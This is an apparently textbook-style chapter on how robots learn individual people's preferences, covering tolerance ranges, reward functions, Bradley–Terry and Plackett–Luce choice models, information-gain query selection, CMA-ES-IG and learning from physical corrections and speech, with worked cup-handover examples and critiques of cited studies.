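Suppose two people both prefer a robot to stand 1 metre away. The first is particular and scores a distance of d metres as 10 − 40(d − 1)², while the second is easy-going and scores it as 10 − 10(d − 1)². If neither minds losing 0.4 points, the first accepts distances from 0.9 to 1.1 metres and the second from 0.8 to 1.2. A robot that stands at 1.15 metres is 15 centimetres too far away for both, but only the second person finds that acceptable.

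The average distance between a robot's settings and people's favourite values is a poor measure of success, because it counts errors that nobody minds and can hide a serious error for someone who accepts only a narrow range of values. Counting how many settings fall within the range each person accepts is better, but the result should be compared with that of a robot that picks at random, because wide ranges are easy to satisfy by chance. If a person accepts 30% of the permitted values, a random choice will satisfy them 30% of the time.

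One can estimate the range by asking people to tune the same parameter several times, as Ingraham and colleagues did. The scatter in their answers combines two kinds of tolerance: a person may accept either of two settings because the settings feel the same, or may feel the difference and not care. The first kind may shrink with practice. An engineer also shouldn't infer the range from another measure, such as energy use. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, a shift of 8% of the stride made no clear difference to energy use, but wearers may still have felt a difference in comfort.

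### One robot that follows and one that waits

Two people can also notice the same quality in a robot and want opposite things. In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people without hospital jobs to play a nurse and collect food, drinks and medicines for a patient. Each did the task twice with the same robot, once with each of two systems. With System 1, the robot followed them around, offered help whenever they moved or turned, and asked them to look at it when they spoke. With System 2, it kept its distance and came over only when they asked or the situation called for it.

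Hriscu and colleagues expected people to prefer System 2. Participants did find it much less intrusive, rating it 1.91 on a five-point scale, against 2.88 for System 1. But 14 preferred System 1, 15 preferred System 2 and 3 had no clear preference. Those who chose System 1 admitted that it was more intrusive but described it as better company in an unfamiliar place. Some of those who chose System 2 said that constant offers of help made them feel less competent. A designer who minimised intrusiveness would have given everyone System 2, against the preference of 14 of the 32 participants.

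We would also expect an even split if nobody cared and everyone chose at random. The reasons people gave suggest that at least some did care, but each person chose only once, so the study can't separate strong opposing preferences from weak ones. Having the same people choose again on another day would help.

The companion paper, *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (Bo, Hriscu and colleagues, 2026), compared the choices of the 29 people who had a preference with their scores on five personality traits. None of the traits significantly predicted which system a person preferred. More neurotic participants found the robot more intrusive, but the choices show that people can find a robot intrusive without rejecting it.

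Gender was the only significant predictor, with men less likely to prefer System 2 (p = 0.041), but the evidence is weak. The odds for men could be anywhere from 1% to 91% of those for women, and with eight or so predictors there is about a one in three chance that at least one would be significant by chance. Bo and colleagues draw conclusions about personality that their figures don't support. For example, they describe extraverts as preferring the less invasive system, although the p-value was 0.145. On this evidence, a robot should ask people which behaviour they prefer rather than infer it from their personality.

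### Can a reward function stand for a preference?

The methods in this field nearly all rest on the idea that a reward function can represent what a person wants. The argument for it has four premises. The person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two trajectories they prefer one or are indifferent. They are consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, however one asks. They are stable for as long as the robot uses them. And they depend only on the features that the robot measures. If all this is true, one can rank the available trajectories from worst to best and number them in order, and those numbers are a reward function. (A weighted sum needs further assumptions, and so does averaging over uncertain outcomes.)

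Completeness fails when a person can't compare two things. The user with weights (1, 1) scores the fast, close trajectory A and the slow, distant trajectory B at 1.1 each. If that user is indifferent between them, they should prefer a slightly faster version of A with features (0.95, 0.2) to B, since it scores 1.15. But someone who is torn between saving time and feeling safe may prefer the faster version to A and still be unable to choose between it and B. No single score can represent this, because B would have to equal both A and something better than A. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this one of their main objections to treating people as reward maximisers, arguing that some human values have no common scale.

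More experimental evidence contradicts the assumption that preferences are consistent. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews decades of studies in which people's answers depended on the form of the question. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. In other studies, people adjusted two options until they considered them equally good, but when they had to choose, they mostly took the one that was better on the attribute they considered more important. Slovic concludes that people often have no existing ranking to report and construct a preference as they answer.

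For the cup robot, this would mean that the weights depend on which question the person is asked. Suppose someone says that a slow handover would be just as good as trajectory A if its clearance were 0.8. That describes trajectory B, which has 0.6 less speed than A and 0.6 more clearance, so the two weights must be equal. If the same person is then asked to choose between A and B, thinks of safety first and takes B every time, the choices imply a larger weight on clearance, say 1 for speed and 2 for clearance. In the narrow kitchen, where the choice was between (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), equal weights favour the fast movement by 1.2 to 1.0, while the weights (1, 2) favour the slow one by 1.7 to 1.5.

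Ingraham and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. People who did not know what they were adjusting still returned to similar settings, which would be odd if they had made up the preference each time. But the participants used the same method every time. To test Slovic's point, they would have had to tune the exoskeleton in one session and choose between pairs of settings in another.

The same experiment counts against stability. Participants who were new to exoskeletons wanted a stronger push as the session went on, and those who already knew about the technology wanted more than the beginners did. A setting from the first ten minutes may therefore be out of date by the end of the first hour. (In other cases the robot's own behaviour changes what people want, which raises problems of its own.)

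Basu and colleagues noted that a few passengers judged the car on aspects of driving that the team had not measured. Better sensors would fix some such cases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally that preferences come from values and reasons that a list of physical measurements leaves out. Someone who sends a helpful robot away because it makes them feel incompetent, for example, is not expressing a preference about distance, and might welcome the same robot at the same distance if it had asked first.

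An engineer can reply that these requirements are too strict, because a reward function only has to predict which of a few dozen handovers a person would like in a particular kitchen this month, not capture that person's values. If someone can't compare two handovers, the robot can usually do either. If preferences drift, the robot can ask again, which takes under two minutes with Ingraham and colleagues' method. Small errors in the weights often leave the result within the tolerance range.

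This reply is mostly right for matters of style, but it fails when the robot leaves the small set of situations the evidence came from. The hurried user's weights, for example, gave the highest score to an arm that hits the person at full speed. The reply also assumes that satisfying the preference is the right aim.

### A patient who prefers exercises that are too easy

Suppose a woman who has had a stroke trains her weak arm with a robot that offers exercises from level 1 to level 10. She asks for level 3, picks it whenever she has the choice, does similar exercises at home and feels good while doing them. Her therapist believes she needs level 6 to regain the use of her hand. Her request, choices, habits and feelings all support level 3, so measuring her preference more accurately would only strengthen the evidence for level 3.

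One could add the benefit to the reward. Suppose level 3 scores 8 for comfort and brings 1 point of recovery a week, while level 6 scores 5 for comfort and brings 4 points. With a weight of *k* on recovery, the robot should choose level 6 if 5 + 4*k* is more than 8 + *k*, which means *k* is greater than 1. But her behaviour during the exercises cannot determine *k*, because she can't feel next month's recovery today. Rouse, in *Actions, Preferences, And Wearable Robots*, proposes using preference as a "meta-criterion", so that the wearer balances the many effects of a device internally. This is sensible for effects the wearer can feel, such as pressure or instability, but the energy studies suggest that it works badly for effects the wearer can't feel. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* says that nobody knows whether users prefer settings that are good for them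 in the long term.

This doesn't mean the robot should simply override her. She may have reasons the therapist has missed, such as pain. She may also give up if the exercises are too hard. She gains 8 points if she stops after two weeks at level 6, but 10 if she does ten weeks at level 3. She probably also wants to recover. In *Patient and clinician perceptions, expectations, and usability of ankle exoskeletons*, a survey that covered people with foot drop (difficulty lifting the front of the foot), 57% of patients ranked effectiveness as a device's most important quality and 13% ranked comfort first. If someone asked this patient what she hopes to do with her hand by the summer, her answer might well favour level 6.

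Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on, instead of maximising anyone's preferences. For a rehabilitation robot, such norms might let the patient set the goal and stop whenever she likes, and let the therapist set the range of difficulty that serves that goal. The robot could then learn the patient's preferences about pace, pauses and how firmly it guides her arm, but it would not treat her liking for level 3 as a reason to keep her there.

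## Learning a reward from comparisons

A rehabilitation patient may not be able to say how many newtons of support she wants from a robot, but she can try two exercises and say which felt better. Preference-based reward learning turns such answers into reward weights. The robot shows the person two or more trajectories, together called a query, and the person picks a favourite or ranks them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people could give consistent comparisons of short clips much more easily than consistent scores.

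To learn from an answer, the robot needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how likely a person with given reward weights is to give each possible answer. If the model assumed that people always pick the trajectory with the higher true reward, a single mistaken answer would permanently rule out the correct weights, so the usual models allow for mistakes.

### The Bradley–Terry model

For a choice between two options, most researchers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For the cup robot's fast, close trajectory A and its slow, distant trajectory B, it reads:

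P(B | w) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

P(B | w) is the probability that a person with reward weights w picks B. R(A) and R(B) are the scores those weights give trajectories A and B, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The exponential turns every score, even a negative one, into a positive number, and the division turns the two numbers into shares that add up to 1.

Only the difference between the scores matters. If B scores 0.5 points more than A, the person picks B 62% of the time. A lead of 1.2 points raises this to 77%, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

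Under the model, people make many errors when two trajectories have similar scores and few when one is much better, which is plausible. However, the model doesn't distinguish a person who can't see the difference between two handovers from one who sees it and doesn't care, because both choose at random.

### Two answers from the cup's recipient

Suppose the robot knows that its user is either hurried, with weights (2, 0), or cautious, with weights (0, 2), and considers both equally likely. It shows trajectories A and B, and the user picks B. Bayes' rule tells the robot how to revise its belief:

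P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the probability of the weights before the answer, P(w | answer) is their probability after it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". For the cautious user, B scores 1.6 and A scores 0.4, so the model gives a 0.77 probability of picking B. For the hurried user, B scores 0.6 and A scores 1.8, so the probability of picking B is 0.23.

| | Cautious | Hurried |
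|---|---|---|
| Belief before the first answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of picking B | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Belief after one choice of B | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Belief after a second choice of B | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The last row comes from multiplying again (0.77 × 0.77 = 0.59 and 0.23 × 0.23 = 0.05) and rescaling so the two numbers add up to 1. If the user picks A on the third round, the belief in "cautious" falls from 0.92 to 0.77, because in this symmetrical example one choice of A exactly cancels one choice of B.

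A real robot typically considers a large sample of candidate weights, rather than just two, and makes the same calculation for each. Repeating the same question is then a poor way to learn, because a choice of B over A supports every candidate that puts more weight on clearance than on speed, including both (1, 1.1) and (1, 5). A question about the narrow kitchen is a better second question, because someone with weights (1, 1.1) would tend to pick the fast movement there and someone with (1, 5) the slow one.

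The calculation only redistributes belief among the candidates the designer allowed. Suppose the user dislikes motor noise and picks B because a slow arm is quiet. After two answers, the robot assigns a 92% probability to her being cautious. Offered a choice between a slow, close handover and a fast, distant one, it will choose the fast one, which makes the noise she was trying to avoid.

### Noisier answers

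People differ in how reliably they answer. Designers represent this by multiplying every score by a number β, which *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) calls the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows the person picks the higher-scoring option more reliably. The cup example used β = 1. With β = 0.25, one choice of B raises the belief in "cautious" from 0.50 to only 0.57, and it takes eight in a row, instead of two, to reach 0.92. With β = 3, one choice of B raises the belief from 0.50 to 0.97.

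β and the size of the weights can't be estimated separately from choices alone. A hurried user with weights (4, 0) and β = 1 has the same probability of giving each answer as one with weights (2, 0) and β = 2. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues therefore limit the length of the weight vector to 1 and use β to describe the noise.

A robot that assumes too high a β will be overconfident in what it infers from each answer. A cautious but distracted person with β = 0.25 will pick A 43% of the time, and a robot that assumes β = 3 will conclude from one such answer that the person is 97% likely to be in a hurry. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, makes the more general point that inference can suffer when the robot does not know how, or how much, its teacher departs from the model.

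Bradley–Terry also handles careless slips badly. If one trajectory scores 10 points more than another, the model gives the worse choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so one wrong button press can shift the robot's odds between two candidate reward functions by a factor of 22,000. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The worse option then has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, and no single answer can shift the odds by more than a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19.

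### An "about equal" button

If two handovers seem equally good, forcing a choice produces a random answer that the robot takes for evidence. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, added an "About Equal" option with the following model:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

Here δ is the smallest difference in score that the person notices, and P(A) has the same form as P(B) with A and B swapped. When δ is 0, the extra option has a probability of 0 and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The table uses δ = 1, as the team did in its simulations.

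| | Picks A | "About equal" | Picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, w = (2, 0) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Balanced, w = (1, 1) | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Cautious, w = (0, 2) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The robot now learns more when the person chooses B. If it starts with even odds between hurried and cautious, that choice raises its belief in "cautious" to 0.85 instead of 0.77, because a person who wasn't sure could have pressed "About equal". An answer of "About equal" does not help the robot distinguish the hurried user from the cautious one, but if the balanced user is also a candidate and all three start at 0.33, it raises the belief in "balanced" to 0.40.

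Christiano and colleagues let people answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs people could not compare. Leaving these pairs out avoids false evidence, but the robot then learns nothing about the trade-offs people find hardest.

### Rankings

With three or more trajectories, the person can put them in order. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of the set, then the best of the remainder, and so on. If Q is the set of trajectories on offer, the probability of picking trajectory i is

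P(i | Q, w) = exp(R(i)) / (sum of exp(R(j)) over every trajectory j in Q)

and the probability of the whole ranking is the product of these choices.

Suppose the cup robot also shows the intermediate trajectory C, with features (0.6, 0.5), and the user ranks B first, C second and A last. A cautious user picks B from the three with probability 0.54 and then C over A with probability 0.65, so the ranking has probability 0.54 × 0.65 = 0.35. For a hurried user, the probability is 0.16 × 0.35 = 0.06. If the robot starts from even odds, its belief that the user is cautious rises to 0.86, compared with 0.77 after a single choice of B over A.

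The formula assumes that adding an option doesn't change the relative appeal of the others, and near-duplicates break this assumption. The balanced user scores A and B equally. If the robot offers A, B and a copy of B, the model predicts that this user will pick each a third of the time. A person who sees the two copies as one option will still pick A about half the time. Because the person picks A more often than either copy of B, the robot will infer that A is worth 0.69 points more than B, although the person values them equally.

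### Choosing what to ask

One comparison between two trajectories gives at most 1 bit of information, and usually much less, so the robot needs to choose its queries well. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose queries by volume removal. The reward weights that the robot considers possible form a region, and each answer makes some of them less likely. The robot picks the query that it expects to remove the most volume from this region.

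After the user answers a query, each candidate w keeps a fraction of its volume equal to P(answer | w), the probability of that answer under w. A query's score is the fraction lost, 1 − P(answer | w), averaged over the candidates and the possible answers. In a driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues learned rewards faster this way than with queries the robot had not actively chosen.

Bıyık and colleagues then proved that no query scores higher than one that shows the same trajectory twice. For such a query, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so every candidate loses half its volume whatever the person says. The total volume halves, but each candidate's share of it stays the same, so the robot learns nothing.

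Volume removal worked in practice because the search for the best query usually got stuck before it reached this maximum. Even so, the method tends to produce pairs that people cannot tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half means asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

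They proposed choosing queries by information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(answer) is how unsure the robot is about what the user will say. H(answer | w) is how unsure a user with weights w would be about the answer. The best query is one that the user can answer confidently but whose answer the robot can't predict. The table compares the two criteria on four queries, for a robot that considers the hurried and the cautious user equally likely.

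| Query | Hurried user picks the second option | Cautious user picks the second option | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A again | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A and a near-copy, (0.88, 0.22) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| (0.9, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.2) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Both criteria rule out the third query, where everyone tends to prefer the first option because it is faster and keeps a greater distance. Only information gain also rules out the copies.

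Selecting comparisons by information gain favours extreme trajectories. A choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would yield 0.47 bits, more than twice as much as the choice between A and B, but in the trajectory (1, 0) the arm hits the person at full speed. A designer has to exclude such movements or show them only in simulation.

Both methods also depend on which queries the robot considers. Bıyık and colleagues searched 500,000 random queries. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) describes a robot that constructs its queries from a continuous range of settings. This approach performed best in every experiment on tuning a wheeled robot's path-following controller, although choosing queries from a fixed pool came close in some.

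### Do people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria on 15 people with two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing objects into baskets) and on 12 people with a real Fetch robot, a single arm on a wheeled base. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each criterion in random order, without knowing which criterion had been used for each question. People rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Those questions also included fewer pairs that people could not tell apart, though this difference was significant only in the two simulations.

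At the end of the simulated tasks, participants saw the best trajectory according to each learned reward, and they significantly preferred the one from the reward learned with information gain. This preference matters more than the ratings of ease, because a robot could ask very easy questions and still learn the wrong weights.

The results are good evidence against volume removal, but weaker evidence for information gain. In the team's simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions, and the human participants never saw random questions. The experimenters also asked participants to rank the features first, to make their answers more consistent. People at home may not have such a ranking in mind.

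Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when the robot should stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a cost in bits, and the robot stops when every question's expected information gain is below its cost. If the cup robot keeps asking about A and B, and the user keeps choosing B, the expected gain falls from 0.22 bits to 0.16 and then to 0.07. At a cost of 0.1 bits per question, the robot should stop after two questions. The proof that this rule is optimal is sound, but it doesn't establish how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. In the simulations, the team tuned the cost on 100 simulated users.

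### Telling the person what to look at

A person may also answer badly because they are paying attention to the wrong features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that has already learned from demonstrations in which the person neglected certain features. The robot discards its beliefs about those features and keeps what it learned about the others, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about the neglected ones. With each question, it also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those.

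In simulation, the revised starting belief improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the revised belief and the explanations each helped the robot recover people's rewards, and using both worked better than using either alone.

The explanations change what an answer means. Suppose the robot asks the balanced user to focus on clearance and the user picks B over A. If the robot assumed that the user had also considered speed, it would overestimate how much clearance matters to them. Merker and colleagues avoid this by leaving the other features out of the choice model. But if clearance is the only feature in question, the robot learns that the user wants more of it and very little about how much speed they would give up to get it, which is the difference between the balanced user and the cautious one.

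### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A Gaussian process can represent a preference for half speed without a specially designed feature. It assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar scores, and it estimates each trajectory's score and the uncertainty in that score. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes how to fit one from comparisons alone. Some earlier methods predicted the outcome of comparing every possible pair instead of scoring each trajectory, which doubled the number of inputs.

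Because of this flexibility, each answer gives information about fewer trajectories. With a weighted sum, a choice of half speed over full speed is informative about the score of every trajectory the arm can make, whereas with a Gaussian process it is informative mostly about trajectories close to the two shown. This is one reason why Bıyık had the robot choose its queries actively.

Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons into deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent both the policy and the reward. Their reward network needs no hand-written features. It computes a reward at each step from what the simulated robot observes and does. A clip lasts one or two seconds, and its score is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the network until the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for 10% of answers being random, gives a high probability to the choices people made. At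 the same time, reinforcement learning trains the policy on the current reward, and the improved policy supplies new clips for people to compare.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different samples of people's answers, then showed people the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

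The method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human answers per task. For Atari games, the team collected 5,500 answers. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, using 900 answers that the researchers gave in under an hour.

These numbers are impressive for tasks of that complexity, but they are a poor fit for personalisation. People took three to five seconds to compare two clips on a screen, so 700 answers took less than an hour. With real handovers lasting 3.2 seconds each, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, watching 700 pairs would take about 75 minutes, not counting the time needed to put the cup back between handovers. On most tasks, contractors judged the clips against a short description of the goal rather than by personal taste, so their answers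 could be pooled, whereas the cautious user would have to supply all 700 herself. A network this flexible can also fit the answers well and still produce bad behaviour.

### Searching and learning at the same time

A robot can also use rankings to search for good behaviour directly, without estimating any weights. A common method is CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), which maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over the possible features. The robot draws a few points from the distribution, performs the corresponding trajectories and asks the person to rank them. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the points that ranked highly and widens it in the directions that led to improvement. Robovie II's search was broadly similar.

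The trouble is that random draws from a cloud often land close together, and people rank similar trajectories unreliably. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, addressed this with an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG, where IG stands for information gain. Each round has four steps:

1. The robot draws a large number of points from the cloud.
2. It sorts them into as many clusters as there are trajectories to show, and takes the centre of each cluster.
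3. The person ranks the trajectories that correspond to these centres.
4. The robot uses the ranking twice, to move and reshape the cloud and to update its belief about the reward weights with the Plackett–Luce model.

Suppose the cloud for the cautious user is centred on a speed and clearance of (0.5, 0.5). Plain CMA-ES might draw (0.48, 0.52), (0.52, 0.50) and (0.45, 0.54), which look almost the same. Clustering might produce (0.38, 0.42), (0.62, 0.45) and (0.50, 0.67). The cautious user can easily see that the last option keeps the greatest distance, and the cloud moves towards more clearance. The algorithm relies on options that lie far apart usually being easier to rank, and never calculates the information gain of a query.

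### Accuracy with 4 features and with 32

Dennler and colleagues compared CMA-ES-IG with plain CMA-ES and with queries chosen by information gain. They simulated 100 users, who each ranked four trajectories per round for 30 rounds, and varied the number of features from 4 to 32.

They measured how well the robot had learned the weights by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights. Alignment is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The lengths of the vectors make no difference. If the true weights are (0, 2) and the robot estimates (1, 2), the alignment is (0 × 1 + 2 × 2) / (2 × √5) = 0.89. They also measured quality, the average true reward of the trajectories the robot showed. The table gives averages over all 30 rounds, so an algorithm that learns early scores better than one that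 reaches the same result late.

| | 4 features | 8 features | 16 features | 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, information gain | 0.928 | 0.849 | 0.606 | 0.374 |
| Alignment, CMA-ES | 0.908 | 0.847 | 0.692 | 0.457 |
| Alignment, CMA-ES-IG | 0.882 | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.517 |
| Quality, information gain | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Quality, CMA-ES | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Quality, CMA-ES-IG | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

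Information gain recovers the weights significantly better than CMA-ES-IG with 4 or 8 features, but CMA-ES-IG does better with 16 or 32. Regret follows the same pattern. CMA-ES-IG's advantage at 32 features is modest, since its alignment of 0.517 corresponds to an angle of about 59 degrees, against 68 for information gain.

The methods also differ in computing time. With 32 features, information gain took 6.3 seconds to find each query, while CMA-ES-IG took 5 milliseconds. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced such delays by choosing queries in batches, but the robot then can't use the answer to one query to choose the next in the same batch.

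In four further simulations (landing a spacecraft, driving, and designing a robot's face and voice), all with 4 features, information gain again learned the weights best. Dennler and colleagues claim that CMA-ES-IG was worse by no more than 0.03 in every task. But for the voice task, they report an alignment of 0.801 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.852 for information gain in their main results, a gap of 0.051, and 0.93 and 0.94 in their appendix. The claim holds for the other three tasks.

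### Handovers and gestures with real people

Fourteen university students aged 19 to 32 then taught two real robots. A JACO arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and Blossom, a small tabletop robot, made gestures to express happiness, sadness or anger. Everyone used all three algorithms on both robots and ranked three trajectories at a time. A neural network had compressed the handovers into 4 features and the gestures into 6.

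| | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapted to me (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| The robot was easy to teach (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall rank (0 = worst, 2 = best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Participants rated CMA-ES-IG as significantly more adaptive than either alternative and ranked it significantly higher overall. They also found it easier to use than plain CMA-ES (p = 0.016), but its lead over information gain was not significant (p = 0.22). This fits the explanation that people find ranking easier when the options are clearly different, whether or not they are good.

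All of these measures are people's own reports about the teaching. Dennler and colleagues did not test whether anybody ended up with a better handover. They could have done so by showing each person the best handover according to each algorithm, without labels, as Bıyık and colleagues did with their two criteria. With 4 to 6 features, the simulations suggest that information gain may well have learned the weights more accurately, even though participants ranked it last.

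### Questions that teach and questions that show progress

People probably ranked information gain last because its questions never seem to get better. Suppose the user's answers have almost established that they are cautious, and the robot only has to check whether speed matters to them at all. It can do this by showing (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5), which differ in speed but not in clearance. The user, who wants the arm to stay far away, sees two more handovers at a middling distance and concludes that the robot has ignored their earlier answers. The choice is also hard, because a truly cautious user scores both handovers at 1.0.

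This explains the zeros in the simulation. The features lie inside a ball centred on zero, so a score of 0 is middling. Choosing queries by information gain favours pairs of options that are far apart but score equally under the current estimate. The pairs farthest apart are on opposite sides of the centre, so they score equally only when both score about 0. A more accurate estimate therefore makes it more certain that the person will see only middling trajectories.

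But the conflict is less severe than a quality of 0.00 against 0.82 suggests. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the differences between features matter, so the cup robot could show (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9) instead. If the arm can make both movements, they reveal just as much about speed, and the cautious user scores each at 1.8. If the features are confined to a ball, options with high rewards have to be closer together, but they can still differ. When the best possible reward is 1, two options with reward *r* can be at most 2√(1 − *r*²) apart, which is 2 at a reward of 0 and 1.2 at a reward of 0.8. A robot could therefore show only fairly good trajectories and keep 60% of the maximum separation.

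Another remedy is to show progress separately from the questions. With every algorithm, Dennler and colleagues' interface had a button that played the trajectory currently estimated to be best. Participants still ranked information gain last, so the button wasn't enough, although some may seldom have pressed it.

Showing only good trajectories also has a drawback, because the search collects most of its evidence near the current favourite and may never show a very different handover that the person would have liked more. With few features, it therefore makes sense to spend the first rounds on informative questions and the later ones on good handovers, but with many features, a person may lose patience long before the robot has learned the weights. Each of the JACO arm's handovers took nine seconds, so just watching 30 rounds of three handovers would take more than 13 minutes.

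## Learning from demonstrations, corrections and words

A person who dislikes how a robot hands her an object can guide its arm through the movement she wants, push the arm away when it comes too close, or tell the robot to keep its distance, all without waiting to be asked. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way to interpret all three. The robot treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of things she could have done, and assumes that she tends to choose options that lead to behaviour she likes.

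### One formula for every kind of feedback

The probability that a person with reward weights w chooses option c from the set C is

P(c | w, C) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / (sum of exp(β × R(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C)

As before, β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. The grounding function, ψ, is new. A reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a push, so ψ maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. If an option could stand for several trajectories, the robot uses their average score. With two trajectories as the options and β = 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

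| Feedback | Options the person chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Push on the arm | Every displacement the person could have caused | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Spoken request | Every sentence the person could have said | Any trajectory that fits the sentence, all equally likely |
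| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The path so far and then standing still, or the rest of the planned path |

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by ε on average, the formula is the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond that. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β.

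The cup robot can also use the formula to interpret a sentence. Suppose it can follow a fast, close trajectory A, a slow, distant trajectory B or an intermediate trajectory C. The user can say "keep your distance", which fits B and C, or "hurry up", which fits A and C. For the cautious user, the trajectories that fit "keep your distance" have an average score of 1.3 and those that fit "hurry up" average 0.7, so she says "keep your distance" with a probability of 0.65. The hurried user says it with a probability of 0.35. If the robot starts from even odds, hearing "keep your distance" raises its probability that the user is cautious to 0.65, whereas a choice of B over A raised it to 0.77. The sentence is weaker evidence because it also fits the intermediate trajectory.

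Now suppose the user could also have kept quiet, in which case the robot would have gone ahead with trajectory A. The same sentence then raises the belief in "cautious" to 0.73, although only the robot's assumption about her alternatives has changed. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot never observes this set of alternatives and may get it wrong.

The option set also determines which weights a robot can learn about. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If the user compares two routes that both reach the goal, the robot learns whether she minds it crossing the rug, but not how much she cares about the goal. The robot can learn about both from a demonstration, because she could have demonstrated a route that ended somewhere else. A push changes the path but not where it ends, so the robot learns only about the rug.

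### A push on the arm

Robot arms usually treat a push as a disturbance. The most common method, impedance control, makes the arm yield like a spring and return to its planned path when the person lets go. Someone who wants more clearance has to push again at the next handover, and at every one after that. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward weights. Their method, which Bajcsy and colleagues first presented in 2017, works as follows:

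1. The robot plans the trajectory that scores highest under its current weights and starts to follow it.
2. The person pushes the arm to a new position.
3. The robot bends the planned trajectory to pass through that position. In Jeon and colleagues' account, it looks for the path closest to the original that keeps the same start and end, and measures closeness in a way that spreads the change smoothly along the path.
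4. The robot compares the features of the two trajectories and updates its weights: new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path). The learning rate α sets how far a single push moves the weights.
5. The robot plans the rest of the task with the new weights.

Suppose the cup robot starts with the balanced weights (1, 1) and is following trajectory A, with features (0.9, 0.2). The user pushes the arm away, and the bent path has features (0.8, 0.5). The push has changed the features by (−0.1, +0.3), so with α = 2 the new weights are (0.8, 1.6). Before the push, A and B both scored 1.1. Now A scores 1.04 and B scores 1.52, so the robot switches to the slow, distant handover. The new weights also apply elsewhere. Losey and colleagues give the example of a person who pushes the arm closer to one table, after which it also moves closer to a second table.

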